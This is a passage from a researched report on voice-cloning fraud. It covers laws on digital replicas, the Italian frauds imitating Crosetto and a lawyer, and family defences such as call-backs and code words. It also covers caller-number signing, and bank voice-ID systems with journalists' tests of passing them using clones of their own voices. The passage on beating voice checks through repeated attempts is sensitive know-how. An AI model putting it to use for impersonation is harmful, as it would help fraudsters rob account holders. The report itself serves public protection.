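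| India's 2026 rules | In force since February 2026 | Anyone whom synthetic media depicts | Platforms and companies offering generation tools, by labelling and removing material |

The NO FAKES bill would matter most because it would reach the most people and companies. It would create a federal right for everyone to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, as Donaldson (2026) explains for the law firm Holland & Knight. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, but on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

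Under the bill, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a replica must be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. Platforms would be liable for knowingly hosting an unauthorised one, and the bill would override future state laws on the subject, according to a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, an analysis by a trade group for the adult industry, puts the maximum liability at $25,000 per work for a platform that follows the required procedures and $750,000 for one that does not.

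Those sums could change how a platform behaves, but they are unlikely to deter a fraudster abroad who has given a false name and already faces prison if caught. In calls that imitate a relative, the relative holds the right to the voice, but someone else loses the money. If the voice Brightwell heard was a clone, her daughter would hold the claim, although Brightwell lost the $15,000. The Danish draft would help them even less, because it covers imitations made available to the public, and a phone call to one person would hardly count.

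Laws could help ordinary people more by putting pressure on the companies that make cloning tools. The ELVIS Act covers anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission, and the NO FAKES bill has a similar provision for tools primarily designed for such copying. A general speech service can argue that most of its customers clone their own voices, and the publisher of a downloadable model can make a similar argument. But the Consumer Federation of America cites the ELVIS Act against Speechify, along with statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington State. If a court accepted that reading, companies would have a strong financial reason to install consent checks that work, though no judgment could recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

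India's rules require firms that offer generation tools to label synthetic media, which for audio means a spoken notice at the beginning. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The spoken notice would make cloned speech useless for a call impersonating a relative, because the caller would have to explain it, but fraudsters will choose software that doesn't add one.

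Britain has no dedicated right over one's voice. In August 2026 more than 80 performers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for one, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). Performers are well placed to lead such a campaign because they can show what they lose when somebody copies a voice they sell. Someone whose voice has no market price would have to prove some other harm or rely on a fixed sum set by law.

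### Does fame decide who is protected?

The argument that most people are left exposed to voice-cloning fraud has three premises: the best detection needs reference recordings of the real speaker, only well-known people have such recordings on file with someone who will check, and the other protections depend on a famous name or a voice with commercial value.

Speaker-specific detectors, which use recordings of the real speaker, have outperformed general ones in some tests, such as those on clips of celebrities and politicians. But general detectors have improved, and Microsoft's caught most of the synthetic voices in role-played telephone calls. No one has run a speaker-specific detector on comparable calls, so it is unclear which kind works better on the telephone. Reference recordings probably help most against cloning systems that a general detector's developers had no examples of. People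 without such recordings are therefore at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the tests on public figures suggest.

Most families have hours of each other's speech in videos and voice messages, but no software to compare it with a caller's voice during a call. One method halved its errors using about four minutes of speech per speaker. A shortage of recordings would be hard to fix, but a phone maker could build the missing software. KT in South Korea already compares callers with recordings of known fraudsters. Comparing callers with recordings of a customer's own contacts would be a similar task, but the contacts would need to agree to it, and the error rates in published tests are still too high for daily calls.

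When a fake video of a president circulates, journalists and researchers have hours or days to compare it with authentic footage. Nobody does this for a private call in a public figure's voice, so the person who answers has to judge it alone, just as they would a call imitating an ordinary person.

Blocked-voice lists protect only public figures, and platform search tools mostly do too. Consent checks and watermarks work the same way for any voice. The laws favour public figures only in part. A warehouse worker in Tennessee has the same legal right over their voice as a country singer, but the singer is more likely to have a lawyer, a measurable loss and a defendant with money. Where a protection does cover everyone, the trouble is usually that companies have applied it badly or that fraudsters can use services without it.

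Protections for famous voices also protect people who aren't famous. A blocked-voice list might stop a retired couple from losing their savings to a trading website recommended by a billionaire's cloned voice. The benefit could be large, because the AI-related investment losses in the FBI's count were more than 100 times the losses from distress calls. If celebrity voices accounted for only 1 per cent of the investment losses, they would still have cost victims more than all the reported distress calls.

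So the argument holds only in a narrower form. Ordinary people are badly exposed to phone calls that use clones of each other's voices, because consent checks are weak and nobody compares the caller's voice with the real speaker's during the call. Public figures are exposed in the same way, and a fraudster can use their voices to reach far more people.

### Two frauds with well-recorded voices

Authentic recordings of a public figure's voice do not by themselves protect people against telephone fraud. Many recordings exist of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, yet in early 2025 callers posing as his staff rang some of the country's richest businesspeople, including the designer Giorgio Armani and the Prada executive Patrizio Bertelli. The calls appeared to come from his staff's numbers.

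The callers said the government needed help to ransom Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The story was timely because Italy had obtained the release of the journalist Cecilia Sala from a prison in Tehran weeks earlier. A voice like Crosetto's then said that his ministry could not pay but that the Bank of Italy would refund the money, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Italian tycoons attacked by fake defence minister in alleged AI scam* (2025).

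Many of the people called were suspicious at once, but Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman who once owned the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Crosetto learned of the fraud when an entrepreneur he had never met contacted him after making a large transfer, and he warned the public on social media. Investigators traced Moratti's money to Dutch bank accounts and froze it. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* reports that the accounts belonged to two Dutch suspects, whom investigators thought might be working for others, and that the callers had allegedly asked Moratti for another million.

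A defence ministry official said the callers had reproduced the minister's voice, but no analysis has been published. The fraud may not have needed a clone. About a decade earlier, when few criminals could clone a voice, a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, with a similar story about hostages. The gang approached more than 150 business leaders, heads of state and other prominent people, most of whom also had doubts, and collected $85 million, nearly $20 million of it from the Aga Khan.

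In the second case, in February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then president of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad, citing technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. A caller then offered to act as intermediary. He sounded like Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman and whom Molesini knew personally. Emails that appeared to come from the firm gave the account details, and Molesini asked the finance director to proceed.

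The bank sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which cites an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The sum was large but within the normal range for a deal of that kind. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation. The reports present the voice cloning as part of a reconstruction of events and mention no test of a recording.

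None of the protections described above would clearly have stopped either fraud:

- Recordings of Crosetto were plentiful, and Il Post notes that people with public roles leave interviews, conference talks and company videos online. Nobody was comparing any of them with the voice on the line, and Molesini's own familiarity with Nastasi made him more confident.
- A blocked-voice list might include a defence minister. It is unlikely to include the managing partner of a law firm, who is well recorded without being a celebrity.
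- Watermarks and likeness searches need someone to examine the audio, and the victims were listening on the telephone.
- Both frauds were already serious crimes, so a new right over one's voice would have added little to the deterrent.

In the Crosetto case, a working consent check might have helped if the fraudsters used a commercial voice-cloning service, but nobody has established that they did. The targets who escaped seem to have done so by doubting the request, which required no recordings of the minister.

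### What an ordinary victim can expect

Both Italian frauds succeeded, but investigators found much of the money. Fideuram raised the alarm, and a Chinese bank returned €40 million almost immediately. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) reports that a court later froze €13 million in Portugal, while Il Post puts the Portuguese sum in the tens of millions. About €36 million is still missing, probably converted into cryptocurrency. The other €59 million or so, 62 per cent of the total, has been returned or is within investigators' reach.

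Ordinary victims should not expect anything like this, and the difference has little to do with their voices.

| Victim | How the money left | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | About €95 million by bank transfer | About €59 million returned or frozen; €36 million missing |
| Massimo Moratti, 2025 | Nearly €1 million by bank transfer | Investigators froze it in Dutch accounts |
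| Sharon Brightwell, 2025 | $15,000 in cash to a courier | No reported recovery |
| Deborah Del Mastro, 2026 | $5,400 in money transfers to Mexico | No reported recovery |

A bank transfer, unlike cash in a box, leaves a record that names the next account, and the receiving bank can hold whatever is still there. Del Mastro drove from shop to shop in the San Francisco Bay Area for about five and a half hours to send her money, according to Retirement Living's report of her evidence to a Senate committee. The recipient can often collect such a transfer in cash soon afterwards. Fraudsters use these methods on ordinary victims because the money is hard to trace and recover, and Fideuram's missing €36 million was apparently lost in a similar way once it left the banking system.

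The size of the loss also matters. Fideuram could call on banks in several countries, and prosecutors in Milan sent formal requests for help abroad. Few police forces would do that for $15,000, even if the victim had paid by bank transfer. Smaller frauds do sometimes lead to arrests. Hassan's letters describe a New York man sentenced to four to eight years in prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who said they had heard their relatives' voices. The letters do not mention any of the families getting their money back.

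Speed matters for an ordinary victim who has paid by bank transfer, as it did for Fideuram. The money may still be in the first account for a few hours, and a call to their bank's fraud line can start the same kind of request that brought back the €40 million. Whether the bank must refund what it cannot retrieve is a separate legal question. Brightwell, who had paid in cash, could only hope that the police would find the courier.

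## Checking the caller without trusting the voice

Someone who hears a relative beg for money on the phone can check the story without judging the voice or having a recording to compare it with. They can hang up, ring the relative on a saved number, contact somebody else who would know, or ask for a code word the family agreed in advance. Telephone companies and banks can add their own checks, mostly on the number a call comes from. There is much less evidence about how many people manage to use these checks when they are frightened.

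### Hanging up and ringing back

Ending the call comes first because it removes the pressure. Arshad reports that the man who rang Deborah Del Mastro told her not to speak and demanded to know if anyone was with her. She discovered the fraud five hours later, when she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where he had promised to release her. She then rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

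Ringing back defeats a perfect clone because a fraudster can choose the number that appears on the victim's screen but not where the victim's call goes. Exceptions are uncommon, but criminals sometimes plant software on a phone to divert its calls, or persuade a mobile company to move somebody's number to a new SIM card. Some landlines also stay connected briefly after only one side hangs up, so ringing back from a different phone is safer.

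A victim who calls back to check has to use a number from their own address book, because redialling the number that just called may reach the fraudster. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the building society Nationwide (2026), a quarter of those aged 25 to 34 said they would call back an unknown number.

A call-back is most likely to fail because nobody answers. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, warns that criminals may watch social media and strike when the relative is abroad and not checking their phone. The caller's story often explains the silence too, as when Brightwell was told that the police had taken her daughter's phone. A daughter could miss the call because she is in a meeting or because she is in a cell, so an unanswered call-back doesn't show whether the story is true. It is a reason to ring someone else rather than to pay.

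Some people cannot bring themselves to hang up on what may be a kidnapped child. They can stay on the line and check on the relative by text, or have somebody else in the room call. A video call can also show that the relative is safe, as it did when Schildhorn's son rang him, but it is safer for the victim to place the call than to receive it. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in November that scammers can fake a loved one's appearance as well as the voice.

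A few people avoid the problem by not answering calls from unknown numbers. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. One participant relied on a grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say will leave a message. Others had missed time-sensitive medical calls by ignoring unknown callers. Many people would not keep to such a rule anyway. *Watching Your Wallet* (Vasconcelos, 2026) describes AARP research in which 22 per cent of American adults answered calls from unknown numbers at least half the time. The rule also does not protect against a call that displays a relative's own number.

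### Reaching somebody else

A fraudster who imitates one member of a family cannot control what the others know. This is why callers insist on secrecy, and why the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* advises ringing another relative or friend even if the caller said to tell nobody. One member of LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then ring that person.

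The victim can also tell the caller to contact another relative. In a March 2023 comment on an earlier FTC alert, a reader named Sue reported two calls that sounded just like her grandson. Each time, it seems, she told the caller to ring his parents for help and hung up. If the story mentions a police station or a hospital, the victim can ring it on a number from its own website, never one the caller supplied.

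This check fails when the victim lives far from family or knows nobody who would be awake. It can also fail when the second person recognises the fraud at once but cannot convince the victim. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) examines what hinders families who try to intervene, using discussions of elder abuse on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba.

### A word agreed in advance

A family code word works because a voice clone copies how a person sounds, not what they know, and a word spoken only in private isn't in any Facebook video. Unlike calling back, a code word can also work when nobody else answers the phone.

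Banks and charities give fairly consistent advice on choosing a safe phrase. *Safe Phrases*, from the British bank Starling, which has campaigned on the subject, recommends a phrase that is simple but random, differs from any password, and is one that relatives share in person. It also suggests changing the phrase occasionally, and immediately if it may have leaked. *AI scams*, from Age UK, a British charity for older people, also advises against sending it by text.

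The person asking for money has to say the code word, and the person called should never offer it or give hints. The call-centre gang in the Dominican Republic trained its staff to pause so that grandparents would supply a grandson's name, and a victim could give away the word in the same way.

A real grandson with concussion may forget the agreed word, so after a wrong answer the family should withhold payment but still check on him. Starling sensibly tells people to hang up, pay nothing and contact the relative by another route if the caller cannot give the word.

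Families that have not agreed on a code word can ask a private question. The FTC suggests this for people who are uncomfortable hanging up, but its examples, such as "What kind of dog do you have?" and a question about last year's Thanksgiving dinner, are poor because people post these details on the accounts from which fraudsters take voices. The FTC itself warns that scammers gather details from social media. A better question requires the caller to volunteer information. One of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants asked a supposed grandson for his name. When he protested that she should know it, she replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

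A code word helps only people who have already agreed one, and most haven't. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026 and announced that 13 per cent had created a family code word, although 81 per cent feared that someone would steal their family's likeness. The page for the full report, Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026), gives 18 per cent for what appears to be the same question. Malwarebytes sells protection against scams, so it has a reason to make people look unprepared, and the true share with a code word may be higher.

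People seem to adopt code words once the fraud reaches people they know. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity to government services, describes a participant whose family agreed on code words after callers with AI-generated voices had targeted older people she knew. No institution had suggested it to them. A spoken code word is one of the few checks that work just as well for people who cannot see a face on a video call.

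### Codes that change every 30 seconds

A fixed word can leak, and LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* mentions that risk in its report on Starling's campaign. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) describes a blogger's alternative, which borrows the six-digit codes that people use to sign in to websites. Every member of the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app. The QR code contains a secret key $K$, and each phone computes

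$$c = f\!\left(K, \left\lfloor \frac{t}{30} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $f$ is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. All the phones show the same code $c$, which changes every 30 seconds. During a suspicious call, each side reads out half of it.

An eavesdropper who hears one code learns nothing useful about the next, and a caller guessing three digits has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The exchange also lets each side verify the other. But a relative who really has lost their phone, or had it taken by the police, cannot read out the code, though they could still remember a spoken word. The scheme also requires every grandparent to install an app and find it during a crisis. It suits families who are comfortable with such apps, and even they would do well to keep a spoken word as a backup.

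### Advice that nobody has tested

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) tells families to create a secret word and to hang up and ring back. The FTC recommends call-backs and private questions, and Starling and Age UK recommend agreed phrases. None of them cites a trial showing that this advice reduces losses, and no published experiment appears to have measured its effect. StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* claims that a safe word can stop AI-assisted scams "in their tracks", which goes beyond the evidence.

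Starling Bank reported in *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) that 28 per cent of British adults thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but its page on safe phrases says that its customers have not reported such scams as an issue. Without reported cases, the bank cannot show that its advice reduced these scams.

The closest thing to an experiment is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which researchers cloned the voices of seven volunteers and used each clone to call a relative or friend of the volunteer from a number that person trusted. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except a code word. Their considered opinion is some evidence, since they had all either received such a call or lent their voice to one, but the study did not test whether code words work.

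Researchers could test code words properly by asking half of a few hundred consenting families to agree on one, waiting three months, ringing them with a cloned voice, and counting how many people asked for the word before agreeing to pay. Nobody knows how many people would remember the word or think to ask for it, and the result would depend on both. LaRubbio and colleagues' participants had confidence in code words, but the researchers point out that someone must suspect a call before using one. Practice might help, and StaySafeOnline offers a rehearsal in which an AI voice may cry or shout while the user practises asking for the word.

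Call-backs and code words are free, and the reasoning behind them is strong enough to act on without a trial. Advice to judge the voice itself deserves less trust. The FBI also tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, and Starling suggests listening for familiar vocal tics. But listeners in experiments were poor at this kind of judgement, and a victim who listens closely to a good clone may be reassured by it.

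### One call, with a word and without

Suppose a grandmother hears her grandson crying on the phone that he has hit someone with his car. A man takes the phone, says he is the grandson's lawyer, and wants $9,000 in cash by evening.

Suppose a grandmother has agreed on a code word with her grandson, and someone claiming to be his lawyer calls to ask for money. She asks for the word before discussing anything else. The caller says her grandson is too upset to talk and doesn't give the word, so she hangs up in under a minute without paying. She then rings her grandson to check that he is safe, because he might really be in trouble and too frightened to remember the word.

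Without one, she has to hang up on a voice she believes. Her grandson is at work and does not answer, and neither does his mother. His uncle answers and says he saw her grandson that morning. She looks up and calls the police station in the town the lawyer named, and the officer has no record of an arrest. This takes perhaps 20 minutes, during which the lawyer rings back three times with a new deadline. She reaches the same answer, but only after resisting the story for much longer and with less to go on.

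If nobody had answered in the second case, the grandmother would still have lost little by waiting, because a real lawyer has an office with a listed number and can take payment the next day. A grandmother who has a code word but panics and forgets to ask for it is in the same position as one who has none.

### What a signed number proves

The number on a telephone's screen is supplied from the caller's end, like the return address on an envelope, but people give it a lot of weight. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made simulated scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who had no warning of the study. They tested ten versions of the call with different features and found that forging the number was highly effective.

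STIR/SHAKEN is a system for signing calls so that a telephone company can tell whether a number is likely to be genuine. It works in four steps:

1. The caller's telephone company decides how far it can vouch for the number. At the highest level, A, it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use that number. At level B it knows only the customer. At level C it knows only where the call entered its network.
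2. It attaches a digital signature covering the two numbers, the time and the level.
3. The companies along the route pass the signature on with the call.
4. The recipient's company checks the signature against the signer's certificate. It can then show a "verified" mark, label the call as suspicious or block it.

American telephone companies had to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and Canadian companies from 30 November that year. A signature can get lost where a call crosses older equipment.

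A valid signature proves that a company vouches for the number, but not who is speaking or whether they are honest. A fraudster who rents a number openly can still get an A attestation for it. Reports conflict about which number Brightwell saw. Signing might have exposed a forged copy of her daughter's number, but it would have verified a stranger's own number, and the caller had an explanation ready for why she didn't recognise it.

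The system also depends on the company that signs the call. The calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary displayed the number of a former state party official, and Lingo Telecom of Texas, which carried them, had given them the highest rating. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers through the audio of the call, which in principle would not require telephone companies to vouch for anyone.

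### Blocking forged numbers

Britain has relied on blocking calls instead of signing them. Huw Saunders, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, said in 2021 that a technical fix for forged numbers would have to wait until the vast majority of people had moved to internet-based telephony. Meanwhile, British phone companies must block calls from abroad that display a British landline number, since foreign call centres have no good reason to show one. This helps against callers who pose as banks.

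The rule left out mobile numbers, which most relatives use, partly because British customers on holiday make real calls from abroad with British mobile numbers. In July 2025 Ofcom proposed a narrower remedy, under which companies would withhold the displayed number on such calls unless they could confirm that the caller was a genuine customer. The victim would then at least not be falsely reassured by a familiar name on the phone.

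Canada ordered its phone companies to block calls that display numbers no numbering plan allows. This stops only forgers careless enough to use an impossible number. The Canadian regulator estimates that 40 per cent of the complaints it receives about unsolicited calls involve forged numbers.

The number of blocked calls, which regulators and telephone companies often count, is a poor measure of fraud because a call centre that loses half its calls can dial twice as many. A better measure is the number of people who lose money to impersonation in the years before and after a rule, ideally compared with a country without it. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* reports that scams impersonating banks and the police rose by 18 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 on a year earlier, years after British companies began blocking calls. The rise does not show that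 blocking failed, because scams might have risen even more without it.

### Is the bank on the line?

A call claiming to be from a bank is easier to check than one claiming to be from a relative, because the bank knows whom its staff are calling. In January 2026 Nationwide added Call Checker to its app. A customer who receives a call can open the app to see whether they are speaking to Nationwide and, if so, the employee's name. The answer comes through the app, so a forged number or a convincing voice can't change it.

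Customers have to think of using Call Checker and then find it under a menu labelled "More". In Nationwide's survey, 28 per cent of people were not confident that they could recognise a genuine call from their bank, and they have the most to gain from the check. But a customer who feels sure of the caller has no reason to open the app. An automatic prompt whenever a customer began a payment during a call would reach those people too. Nationwide says its older service, Scam Checker, prevents £300,000 a month in losses, but that figure does not include Call Checker, which was new when the bank published it.

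British customers of other banks can dial 159, a shared number that connects them to their own bank. STV News' *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* lists 17 banks that can be reached this way. The number is short enough to remember, so customers can call back without looking one up.

Customers can also recognise a false bank call by what the caller says. Lloyds tells customers that a bank will never ask them to move their money and that the words "safe account" always mean a scam. In Nationwide's survey, 31 per cent of people mentioned requests to transfer money as a tactic, 34 per cent mentioned requests for security codes, and 15 per cent mentioned instructions to lie to the bank. A customer who knows that no bank makes such requests does not need to check who is calling.

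### Screening by the phone

Google's Call Screen and Apple's Call Screening answer calls from unknown numbers with an automated voice, ask who is calling and why, and show the reply as text. The owner reads "It's me, I've had an accident" instead of hearing a sobbing voice, and has a moment to ring the real relative. Neither screening nor the scam detector on Google's phones checks calls from saved contacts, so a call that forges a saved contact's number gets through both.

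Spoken warnings may help people who answer scam calls. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025), researchers cold-called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people with simulated scams. Some heard no warning, some a short one, and some a longer one that explained what kind of scam the call resembled. Participants in both groups found the explanatory warning effective. One participant understood the warning but carried on, hoping to keep the scammer busy and away from "some poor little old lady", so counts of ignored warnings can include people who were never deceived. The study used common scams, such as calls from a supposed government agency, and a warning might be less effective when the caller sounds like the listener's child.

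### The American rule on AI robocalls

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A company therefore needs the recipients' consent before using one in a robocall, an automated call placed to many people. Senior Media Hub, a website for older people, leaves out the exception for calls made with consent when it describes such robocalls as illegal, with fines of more than $23,000 per call.

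The best-known enforcement case concerned the Biden calls, which went out the month before the ruling. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million in a settlement with the FCC. The FCC cited the company's failure to apply STIR/SHAKEN properly, so the penalty was based on the rules about caller numbers.

That approach suits mass calling, because thousands of identical calls leave a pattern that investigators can trace to one carrier, and the carrier has an address and money to lose. In a relative call, by contrast, one person rings one victim, often using a human voice for most of the conversation, so there may be no robocall at all. A few seconds of cloned sobbing might still count as an artificial voice under the Act, but a fine is no more likely to deter a fraudster than the laws on likeness are. The victim usually cannot say which carrier handled the call, and may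 not be able to show that the voice was synthetic.

The rule can reduce one kind of exposure by giving carriers that fear a fine a reason to turn away customers who place automated calls in bulk, including those who use them to find victims. When a scammer then calls a victim, the victim's defence is still to hang up and ring someone. In its 2026 survey of 1,696 American adults, AARP found that most recognised common scam tactics but many remained exposed, and it concluded that education was "important but not sufficient on its own".

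## Identifying a customer by telephone

An employee who answers a bank's telephone has a minute or two to decide whether the caller is the account holder. Many banks and government agencies use software to help by comparing the caller's voice with earlier recordings of the customer. The software is good at rejecting strangers who speak in their own voices, but journalists have repeatedly got past it with clones of their own voices.

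### From enrolment to a score

An Irish bank's guide for its customers, AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The bank confirms the customer's identity in its normal way.
2. The customer repeats a short phrase, "My voice is my password", and software turns the recordings into a voiceprint.
3. The bank texts the customer to confirm the enrolment. The text would also alert a customer who had not asked for one.
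4. On later calls the customer says the phrase again. The software compares it with the stored voiceprint and produces a score for how closely the two match.

The bank then sets a threshold, and callers who score above it pass. Nuance's Freespeech, the software the Australian Taxation Office chose, can send the score to a call centre's telephone system or to an employee's computer, according to iTnews' *ATO to bring voice biometrics to mobile app*. A telephone system can open an automated menu based on the score alone, whereas an employee can weigh it against what the caller says.

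Enrolment varies from bank to bank. Lloyds needs at least three strong recordings of the phrase, according to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*. Chase, one of the largest American banks, needs no phrase and can start creating a voiceprint while a customer talks to an employee about something else, according to its *Security as unique as your voice*. Customers who don't want a voiceprint can answer security questions instead, but they have to know they have the choice.

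Voice checks are the main case in which someone holds reference recordings of an ordinary person. During the call, the bank compares the caller's voice with the customer's recorded speech. A good clone also resembles those recordings, so this comparison gives limited protection. A speaker-specific detector could make better use of the recordings, but a five-word phrase contains only a few of the sounds the detector compares. Chase's method could gather several minutes of ordinary speech in a single call, about as much as the detector in *Profiling the Voice* needed for an average speaker.

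### Strangers, customers and clones

A bad line, a cold or a noisy room lowers a customer's voice-match score, so a threshold high enough to keep out impostors also rejects some real customers.

The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average is 75 for real customers, 72 for clones and 30 for human strangers. The clone average is a cautious choice, since Clark and colleagues' clones sometimes scored above the real speaker.

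| Threshold | Real customers refused, per 1,000 | Human impostors admitted, per 1,000 | Clones admitted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 23 | 986 |
| 60 | 67 | 1 | 885 |
| 70 | 309 | Fewer than 1 | 579 |
| 80 | 691 | Fewer than 1 | 212 |

The bank can reasonably guard against human impostors by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. This cuts the number admitted from 23 to 1, but about 60 more real customers in every thousand have to prove their identity some other way. No threshold works well against clones. At 80, the bank would refuse seven in ten real customers and still admit a fifth of the clones.

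A supplier that tested this software on human strangers could truthfully advertise a false acceptance rate of a little over 0.1 per cent at a threshold of 60. At that rate, a bank that received 10,000 fraudulent calls in a year would expect to admit 13 or 14 of them. If 100 of those callers used clones, the bank would admit about 100 callers in all, and nearly nine in ten of them would be using clones. To know its exposure, a bank has to ask for the acceptance rate on recent clones, measured over the telephone.

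The number of attempts matters as well. If a caller has probability $p$ of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the probability of passing at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, the clone in the example, which passes 21 per cent of the time at a threshold of 80, would pass at least once in three attempts 51 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, but limiting failed attempts is still an easy defence. *Waterloo researchers uncover flaw in voice authentication systems* (University of Waterloo, 2023) reported laboratory success rates of up to 99 per cent within six tries.

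### What journalists reached

Between 2023 and 2024 journalists from four news organisations cloned their own voices and rang institutions where they held accounts.

| Institution and year | Tester | What the tester had besides a clone | What the tester reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, February 2023 | Joseph Cox, Vice | His date of birth | Balances and a list of recent transactions, after several refusals |
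| Chase, 2023 | Joanna Stern, The Wall Street Journal | Her own account | An employee in the call centre |
| Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, 2023 | A Guardian Australia reporter | His own account | His Centrelink account |
| Santander, 2024 | Shari Vahl, BBC | Her registered telephone | The point at which the automated line asked why she was calling |
| Halifax, 2024 | Shari Vahl, BBC | Her registered telephone | Past the voice check |

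Some headlines overstate what the tests achieved. OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023) summarises Stern's experiment as a bypass of her bank's security, but FutureParty reports that passing the voice check connected her with a representative, who might have asked for more proof of identity. Her father and sister also mistook the clone for her on the telephone, though they said afterwards that something was off.

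Cox got further, reaching his account information with a clone of his voice and his date of birth, as he describes in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. Fraudsters can often find dates of birth in leaked data. Lloyds' system refused the clone several times before accepting it. Switching him to another check after two or three failures might have stopped him, but nothing in the article suggests that Lloyds did so.

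The Australian test affected the most people, because two agencies relied on the same kind of check. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Taxation Office customers had used voiceprints by the end of February 2023. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that Centrelink claimed at the time that its system could tell a live speaker from a recording, but the clone still passed.

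Santander also tells customers, in *Telephone Banking*, that its software will recognise an impersonator or a recording. Vahl had fooled the software with a recording of a synthetic voice, and she reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that the test worked again from her kitchen with ordinary equipment. Her main advantage was calling from her own telephone, because Santander's system recognised the number before it asked for her voice. Santander may have improved its software since then, but it hasn't published a test that shows this.

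### Demonstrations and thefts

All these testers rang their own accounts, so they knew the details, could make good recordings of themselves, and risked nothing by failing. The tests showed that clones could pass the software, but not that criminals were using them this way. Lloyds told Vice that it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud its customers, and Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud through its voice check.

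The supplier Nuance saw its first successful deepfake attack on a financial client in late 2022, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This is the nearest thing to a confirmed criminal success, but the article names neither the client nor a victim, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack got past a voice check or stole any money.

The same article describes a caller who used a synthetic voice to pose as a bank customer, Clive Kabatznik, and tried unsuccessfully to get an employee to move money. Flitter and Cowley reported that the caller had probably forged Kabatznik's number, and that videos of Kabatznik speaking at a conference and a fundraiser were online. The clone was meant to deceive a banker who dealt with him, so withdrawing voice software would not have removed the danger.

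Gary Cunningham, a 76-year-old Houston man, alleges that criminals broke into his email and then used a clone of his voice to persuade his accountant to redirect a business transfer. He is suing his bank over the $20,000 he lost, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Houston senior citizen takes on bank after AI voice-clone con*. He was on a flight to Chicago at the time of the call. His accountant believed she was talking to him, but a listener's certainty is the weakest grade of evidence.

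Britain's National Trading Standards has found criminals using voice clones in bulk. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* says that callers pretend to conduct a "lifestyle survey", collect personal and financial details, and use clones of the victims' voices to set up direct debits. Which?'s *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* adds that the payments go to banks and other financial providers without the victim's knowledge. The scam resembles the "Can you hear me?" rumour of 2017, but this time a public body says it has evidence. In a sense these are false customer calls, but the criminals used the cloned voices to make an agreement sound genuine, not to match a voiceprint.

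None of these cases is a documented theft in which a clone passed a bank's voice check and money then left the account. This is limited reassurance, because a clone that passes looks to the bank like a successful check, and the bank may later blame a stolen password or the customer. Banks also have little reason to publish such cases.

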